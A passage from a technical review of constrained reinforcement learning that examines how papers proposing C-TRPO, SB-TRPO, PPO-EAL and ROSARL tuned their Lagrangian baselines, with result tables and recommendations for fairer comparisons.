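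The adjustment rule transfers across tasks better than any fixed λ, but the evidence for one universal rate is limited to four tasks with the simplest robot, all at a cost limit of 25. Slow adaptation matters more when the limit is strict, rewards are large or training is short, because λ then has to change more or has less time to change. Rescaling the gradients removes the effect of reward units, but not the differences between tasks or limits.

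Nearly all of these experiments use PPO, whereas the best-supported difference in the large tables is that TRPO-Lag has a lower cost than CPO. Better tuning of λ would be unlikely to reverse that difference, because the Lagrangian method is already ahead, but tuning CPO might, for instance by training it with a lower limit. OmniSafe's results show no clear difference between PPO-Lag and FOCOPS. Both adjust a multiplier from the measured cost, so a modest change to the multiplier's learning rate in either method could change which performs better.

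## How papers proposing new methods tuned their Lagrangian baselines

Researchers who propose a new method usually also choose the settings for its baselines. Bad multiplier settings alone can keep a Lagrangian agent over the cost limit, which can make the new method look like an improvement when it isn't. Recent papers differ a lot in how well they guard against this. In one comparison from December 2025, every Lagrangian baseline ran with a cost limit of zero, at which the plain update can never lower λ.

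### Four comparisons with Lagrangian baselines

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) proposed C-TRPO, a method related to CPO that becomes more cautious as the policy approaches the cost limit. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) introduced a method for tasks where any cost is unacceptable. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) added a squared penalty to PPO-Lag. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) dropped the constraint and let the agent learn how heavily to penalise unsafe states.

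| | C-TRPO | SB-TRPO | PPO-EAL | ROSARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim over Lagrangian baselines | similar return, fewer violations during training | better balance of return and violation-free episodes | higher reward within the limits | safer policies that still complete the task |
| Baseline code | unclear | SafePO | the team's own | OpenAI's |
| Search over λ's settings | unclear | none, defaults kept | none reported | unclear, but the team compared cost limits |
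| Search for the new method | two settings varied on one task | one setting, from 0.6 to 0.9 | penalty factor varied on one task | no penalty to set by hand |
| Cost limit | apparently 25 | 0, with some reruns at 15 | 0.005 to 1 per cent of steps | 0 |
| Seeds | 5 | 5 | 5, for its own method on one task | 10 on the main task |
| PID-Lagrangian baseline | yes | yes | no | no |

An "unclear" entry is not evidence of a weak baseline, since the team may have tuned it carefully.

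The table leaves out the papers that introduced PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP and P3O. Benchmark teams have since rerun all four methods, and those reruns test the methods more directly than auditing the original baselines would.

### C-TRPO and violations during training

C-TRPO adds a term to TRPO's measure of policy change that grows steeply as the estimated cost nears the limit. A step that raises cost therefore uses up the permitted change sooner. If the policy still exceeds the limit, C-TRPO ignores reward and lowers cost, as CPO does, until the cost falls to 80 per cent of the limit.

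Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine methods, including PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, on four navigation and four velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. C-TRPO finished within the cost limit with a return close to the best, but so did TRPO-Lag, on average. They claim that C-TRPO improves on TRPO-Lag by having lower cost regret, the excess over the limit summed over training.

This claim is narrower and more believable than "better than Lagrangian methods". The 2020 PID study showed that multiplier tuning affects this kind of claim most. The C-TRPO comparison includes a PID method built on PPO, but the matched baseline would have been TRPO-PID.

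The 80 per cent rule also gives C-TRPO a safety margin. With a limit of 25, the agent keeps lowering its cost until it reaches 20. Milosevic and colleagues checked whether this margin explained C-TRPO's advantage over CPO by running both methods with and without it. The margin made CPO safer, but C-TRPO without the margin still had lower regret than CPO with it. This was a good control, and TRPO-Lag should have had one too. The nearest equivalent would be to train TRPO-Lag with a limit of 20 and evaluate it against a limit of 25.

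C-TRPO's own tuning seems modest. The team used the same settings on all eight tasks, but chose the formula for the extra term partly because it performed best in their experiments.

### PPO-EAL and the missing PID baseline

Ding and colleagues tested PPO-EAL in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator that runs on graphics processors, and not on Safety-Gymnasium. Their constraints cap the share of steps on which, for example, a joint moves too fast. They wrote their own versions of PPO-Lag, P3O and APPO, another method that adds a squared term to the Lagrangian. These are the average rewards near the end of training, with PPO-EAL in its stronger version, which has an extra "momentum" term in the update of λ:

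| Task | PPO, no constraint | PPO-Lag | PPO-EAL with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 596.4 | 597.4 | 597.7 |
| Balancing a double pendulum | 577.3 | 575.3 | 577.3 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 18.5 | 18.7 | 33.7 |
| Walking on four legs | 27.2 | 27.1 | 27.6 |

The paper counts both constrained methods as safe on all four tasks. On three of them, PPO-EAL's lead over PPO-Lag is at most 2 per cent.

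The robot arm is the exception, but PPO-Lag's result there probably has little to do with its multiplier. Unconstrained PPO scored no higher than PPO-Lag, while P3O and APPO both scored over 33. Unconstrained PPO must therefore have converged to a poor policy, and PPO-Lag may have done the same. More seeds would show whether this was bad luck.

Ding and colleagues report five seeds only for their own method, PPO-EAL, on the walking task. With momentum, two of the five runs met every limit, one narrowly missed and two failed. The main comparison used one of the two that passed. All five earned more reward than PPO-Lag's 27.1, so a small advantage in reward is plausible. One PPO-Lag run is too few to tell whether PPO-EAL meets the limits more reliably.

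The paper gives no starting value or learning rate for PPO-Lag's multiplier, and it reports no sensitivity tests for PPO-Lag. It does report them for PPO-EAL, using five sizes of the squared penalty and six combinations of limits. These tests may not have been a search for the best settings, but they give some idea of how PPO-EAL behaves when its settings change.

Ding and colleagues did not run a PID-Lagrangian baseline, which they describe as hard to tune because it has three gains. Yet their momentum version updates λ by

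new λ = max(0, old λ + α (C − d) + k (C − previous C)),

and this rule is itself close to PID control. Suppose the cost falls from 50 to 40 and then to 30. The last term contributes −10k twice, for a total of −20k, which is k times the difference between the latest cost and the first. As long as λ stays above zero, the intermediate costs always cancel in this way. Apart from a constant, the term therefore acts as a proportional term, the part of PID control that did most to reduce oscillation in the 2020 study. The missing baseline is thus the existing method most similar to the new one. Without it, the experiment cannot show how much the squared penalty adds to a multiplier with proportional control.

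In the paper's trials on a real robot fitting gears onto a shaft, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 trials and plain PPO in 30 per cent. PPO-Lag was not tested on the robot, so these results do not show how it compares with PPO-EAL.

### SB-TRPO and a cost limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues want near-certain safety, so they look for policies that complete whole episodes without any cost. They argue that no amount of cost is acceptable when a robot works near people, because a single collision can be a catastrophe. In their view, a limit such as 25 confuses the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. This is a good reason to study a limit of zero, since a limit of 25 permits the cost they want to prevent.

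At each update, SB-TRPO computes the largest cost reduction possible within the permitted policy change. It requires only a fraction β of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. In the toy case used earlier to compare CPO and PCPO, CPO's recovery step was (−1, 0). With β at 0.75, SB-TRPO takes the step (−0.75, 0.10), which gives up a quarter of the cost reduction for a little progress on the harmless parameter.

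Wagner and colleagues trained SB-TRPO and ten baselines from SafePO on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 20 million steps, or 1,000 updates, per run. They kept SafePO's default settings for the baselines but changed the limit to 0. Ji and colleagues had published those settings with a limit of 25.

As in GUARD, a limit of zero means that λ can never fall. Adam does not help, because an average of gradients that all point the same way still points that way. At a steady cost, λ rises by 0.035 per update, and PPO-Lag's weight on reward, 1/(1 + λ), shrinks as follows:

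| Updates | λ | Weight on reward |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 50% |
| 257 | 9 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 35 | 3% |

λ rises more slowly when the cost falls, because Adam divides each step by a measure that still includes the earlier, larger gradients. If the cost is 100 for the first 100 updates and 20 from then on, λ ends at about 18, and reward has a weight of about 5 per cent. The best fixed values of λ that Spoor and colleagues found on easier tasks were below 5 at a cost limit of 25 and below 8 at a limit of 10.

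The PID baseline has the same problem, but it develops faster. Its integral gain is 0.01, so if the controller works on unscaled costs, a steady cost of 20 raises the integral term to 9 within 45 updates. CPPO-PID finished with a negative return on all four Push and Goal tasks.

OmniSafe's results at a limit of 25 give a rough idea of what the change of limit did to TRPO-Lag. Each cell shows return and then cost:

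| Task | TRPO-Lag, limit 25 (OmniSafe) | TRPO-Lag, limit 0 | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 26 | 0.1 / 17 | 2.4 / 18 |
| CarGoal2 | 3.7 / 40 | 0.3 / 16 | 2.1 / 18 |
| Hopper velocity | 1,392 / 11 | 160 / 2.1 | 860 / 0.0 |
| Swimmer velocity | 81 / 22 | 21 / 6.3 | 49 / 0.9 |

The codebases and training lengths differ, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, TRPO-Lag at its usual cost limit had a higher return than SB-TRPO on all four tasks, but also a higher cost. With a limit of zero, it lost most of its return, and on the two Goal tasks its return was far lower than SB-TRPO's at about the same cost.

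This account fits PPO-Lag less well. On the Goal tasks, PPO-Lag earned slightly more reward than SB-TRPO, but with costs of 42 and 54. A multiplier that had grown too large should have made the agent too cautious to incur such high costs. The one-way multiplier therefore probably explains much of TRPO-Lag's failure, but not all of the Lagrangian baselines' problems.

### Is the one-way multiplier a flaw in the method or in the settings?

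Wagner and colleagues point out that λ can only increase under a zero limit, and they present this as a weakness of Lagrangian methods. They are partly right, because the usual argument that a finite λ is enough assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, and no policy has a cost below zero.

However, a developer who wanted zero cost from TRPO-Lag could cap λ, decay its learning rate during training, or set a small positive cost limit. The results for FOCOPS and CUP suggest that a cap matters a great deal. Both methods used a ν of 2, which appears to be the maximum weight on cost. If so, the penalty stopped growing early in training. Both methods had returns between 6 and 7.2 on the two Goal tasks, about three times SB-TRPO's, with costs of 86 to 110. A cap of 2 was evidently too low for safety, and nobody tried 5 or 10.

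Wagner and colleagues also write that the results depend heavily on the initial value of λ. In their experiment, the initial value of 0.001 can hardly have mattered, since a single update adds 35 times that amount. The learning rate mattered more, and they tested only its default value.

The baselines differ from SB-TRPO in other ways too. SB-TRPO uses 50 iterations to approximate H⁻¹, the inverse matrix that second-order methods need, while TRPO-Lag and CPO use 15. It also adds less damping to that calculation and allows up to 100 cuts in its line search, compared with 15 for the baselines. Unlike the baselines, SB-TRPO has no critics in the main experiment, but a version with critics gave similar results once β was raised to 0.8. The paper reports no such check for the other differences, so comparing SB-TRPO with TRPO-Lag does not isolate the effect of the new method, even though both build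 on TRPO.

The zero limit also hurt methods that were not Lagrangian. CPO had a negative return on five of the seven tasks. Wagner and colleagues found that most of its updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed against it, which suggests that it spent much of its training on recovery steps. C-TRPO, the improvement proposed in the 2024 paper, has the same kind of recovery step and also had negative returns on five tasks.

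### The reruns at a limit of 15

Wagner and colleagues did test a looser limit. They reran TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO and C-TRPO on four tasks with a limit of 15. Their main measure is "safe reward", the average return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero. The table gives safe reward and then the percentage of episodes without any violation:

| Method and limit | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Swimmer velocity |
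|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 99% | 0.33 / 79% | 1.6 / 68% | 48 / 98% |
| TRPO-Lag, 0 | 11 / 81% | −0.49 / 78% | 0.09 / 79% | 1.3 / 33% |
| TRPO-Lag, 15 | 6.8 / 44% | 0.29 / 64% | −0.18 / 82% | 0 / 0% |
| RCPO, 0 | 10 / 90% | −0.48 / 84% | −0.01 / 85% | 7.0 / 67% |
| RCPO, 15 | 9.4 / 61% | 0.43 / 60% | 1.0 / 71% | 0 / 0% |

The paper concludes that relaxing the limit can make the baselines much less safe without a matching gain in reward. This is clearly true of the Swimmer. An agent that runs close to the speed threshold and exceeds it on an average of 15 steps per episode can easily have a violation in every episode, even though its average cost looks moderate.

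On Point Goal, TRPO-Lag gained nothing from the looser limit, which counts in the paper's favour. But RCPO went from no useful return to 1.0, with 71 per cent of its episodes still free of violations. SB-TRPO's return of 1.6 is higher, at a similar level of safety. Both returns have a standard deviation of 0.5 over five seeds, so an approximate 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 1.3. Changing only the limit therefore brought RCPO close enough to SB-TRPO that results from five seeds do not clearly separate them.

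It was also odd to stop at a limit of 15, which is strict for Point Goal but very loose for the Swimmer, where a limit of 1 might have been more suitable. When Wagner and colleagues varied β from 0.6 to 0.9, SB-TRPO's results traced a line from higher reward to higher safety. Most baselines fell below this line, but each was a single point. Varying the limit would have given TRPO-Lag and RCPO their own lines and made the comparison fairer.

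Based on this experiment, someone who wants violation-free episodes should probably use SB-TRPO rather than SafePO's Lagrangian methods with the limit set to zero. The experiment doesn't show that SB-TRPO beats a Lagrangian method tuned for the same goal. It also doesn't apply to the usual problem with a limit of 25, because SB-TRPO does not directly support arbitrary positive limits.

SB-TRPO also does not reach near-certain safety on the harder tasks. On Point Goal, 32 per cent of its episodes had a violation. The average cost across all episodes was 18, so the episodes with violations must have averaged about 56. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall and recommend additional safeguards during deployment.

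### An earlier comparison at zero

Nangue Tasse and colleagues had already set the limit to zero for TRPO-Lag and CPO in 2023, but they describe zero as the best value they found. They also changed PointGoal1 so that the episode ends at the first collision with a hazard.

This makes the choice of zero less surprising. If a collision incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, no episode can have a total cost above 1. A limit of 1 or more would then constrain nothing, and λ would fall to zero. Useful limits lie between 0 and 1. For example, a limit of 0.05 would allow a collision in at most one episode out of 20. A team that tried only whole numbers would therefore find that zero worked best.

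Their own method, built on TRPO, replaces the reward in an unsafe state with a penalty equal to the lowest value the agent has estimated so far minus the highest. Because it uses a running minimum and maximum, this penalty can never shrink either. Yet Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that their agents learned to complete the tasks while avoiding unsafe states. A penalty that only grows can therefore work, at least when a violation ends the episode. How fast it grows probably matters more, and in TRPO-Lag the learning rate controls that.

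### What the neutral tables add

In OmniSafe's navigation results, the older methods exceeded the limit on more tasks than either TRPO-Lag or PPO-Lag did. P3O exceeded it on all eight tasks, and CUP, FOCOPS and PCPO on seven each.

In the abstract of the FOCOPS paper, Zhang and colleagues compare their method with CPO, not with Lagrangian methods. They claim that it performs better than second-order approaches such as CPO on high-dimensional control tasks while approximately satisfying the constraint. In OmniSafe's velocity results, FOCOPS has a higher return than CPO on four of the six tasks and is within the limit on all four. On the navigation tasks, its average cost is lower than CPO's, but so is its average return. These results support the claim fairly well for running robots, but less well for robots that steer around hazards.

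In OmniSafe's table, the newer methods may be the badly tuned ones. Weak tuning could explain P3O's poor results there, just as it could explain a poor Lagrangian baseline in another paper.

There is some evidence of this for P3O. In the C-TRPO experiments, which also used Safety-Gymnasium, P3O's average final cost was well below the limit, and it had less cost regret than C-TRPO but a lower return. That is almost the opposite of its behaviour in OmniSafe's navigation results. In the SB-TRPO experiments, though, P3O had a cost target of zero and still averaged costs between 28 and 40 on Car Push and both Goal tasks. Its penalty factor was 10, and a larger one might have lowered the cost, so poor tuning remains a possible explanation.

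The reply is weaker for CUP, since some of its inventors belong to the group behind OmniSafe. CUP also ended over the limit in the C-TRPO experiments and had a cost of 110 on both Goal tasks in the SB-TRPO paper. The SB-TRPO result relies on the same group's code, though, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. A better setting for CUP, such as a higher ceiling on its weight, may exist but has yet to be found.

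### Weak, tuned and undecided baselines

These comparisons fall into three groups:

- **The baseline was weak.** SB-TRPO belongs here, at least as evidence about Lagrangian methods in general. Its multipliers ran at a default rate chosen for a different limit and could not come down.
- **The baseline was tuned.** The clearest example is the 2020 PID study, with its wide range of learning rates for the plain method. *Saute RL* also reports considerable tuning of its PID-Lagrangian baseline.
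- **Not enough information to tell.** PPO-EAL belongs here because it omits the multiplier settings. For C-TRPO, the open question is how its team set λ for TRPO-Lag. ROSARL's team searched over cost limits, which is more than most did, but this leaves open how carefully it tuned λ's learning rate.

The 2017 CPO paper, which tried only two learning rates for the multiplier, falls between the first two groups.

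None of this is a sign of bad faith, since published defaults are easy to reproduce and save a team from defending its own choices. Wagner and colleagues list every setting, give the commands for repeating their runs and state that λ cannot fall. Readers can see that their baseline is weak only because they reported it so fully. When a paper doesn't list its settings, readers can't tell whether its baseline has the same problem or is much better.

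The sorting also concerns the evidence, not the methods. C-TRPO may well violate limits less than a carefully tuned TRPO-Lag, but an experiment with a weak baseline cannot establish that.

### What a fair comparison would report

The most useful addition would be the tuning budget, meaning which settings the team tried for each method, on which tasks, and how it chose among them. Suppose a team can test 12 combinations per method. For TRPO-Lag, it could try four learning rates for λ with three proportional gains, including zero to cover the plain version as well as the PID-like one. For SB-TRPO, it could try four values of β with three sizes of policy change. With three seeds on each of two tuning tasks, each method would need 72 runs. The team would then run the best combination for each method with ten new seeds on tasks not used in the search.

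Both methods should also share everything that isn't being tested. For example, SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lag could use the same critics, line search and number of iterations to approximate H⁻¹. If a new method has a built-in safety margin, as C-TRPO does, the baseline should get one too.

Results at one cost limit are not enough to show whether a new method is better throughout or just more cautious. A plot of return against cost at limits of, say, 5, 15 and 25 would show this. If the goal is zero cost, the team could train the Lagrangian baseline with several small limits and several ceilings on λ, then pick the version with the best return among those with enough violation-free episodes. The training limit would then be an ordinary setting to tune, and the strict requirement would apply to the finished policy. This would meet Wagner and colleagues' objection to positive limits without forcing λ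 to rise forever.

Papers should plot the multiplier λ throughout training, along with the results of every run. Such a plot makes it easy to see whether λ is still climbing at the last update or never gets far from zero. Most codebases could log λ with almost no extra work.
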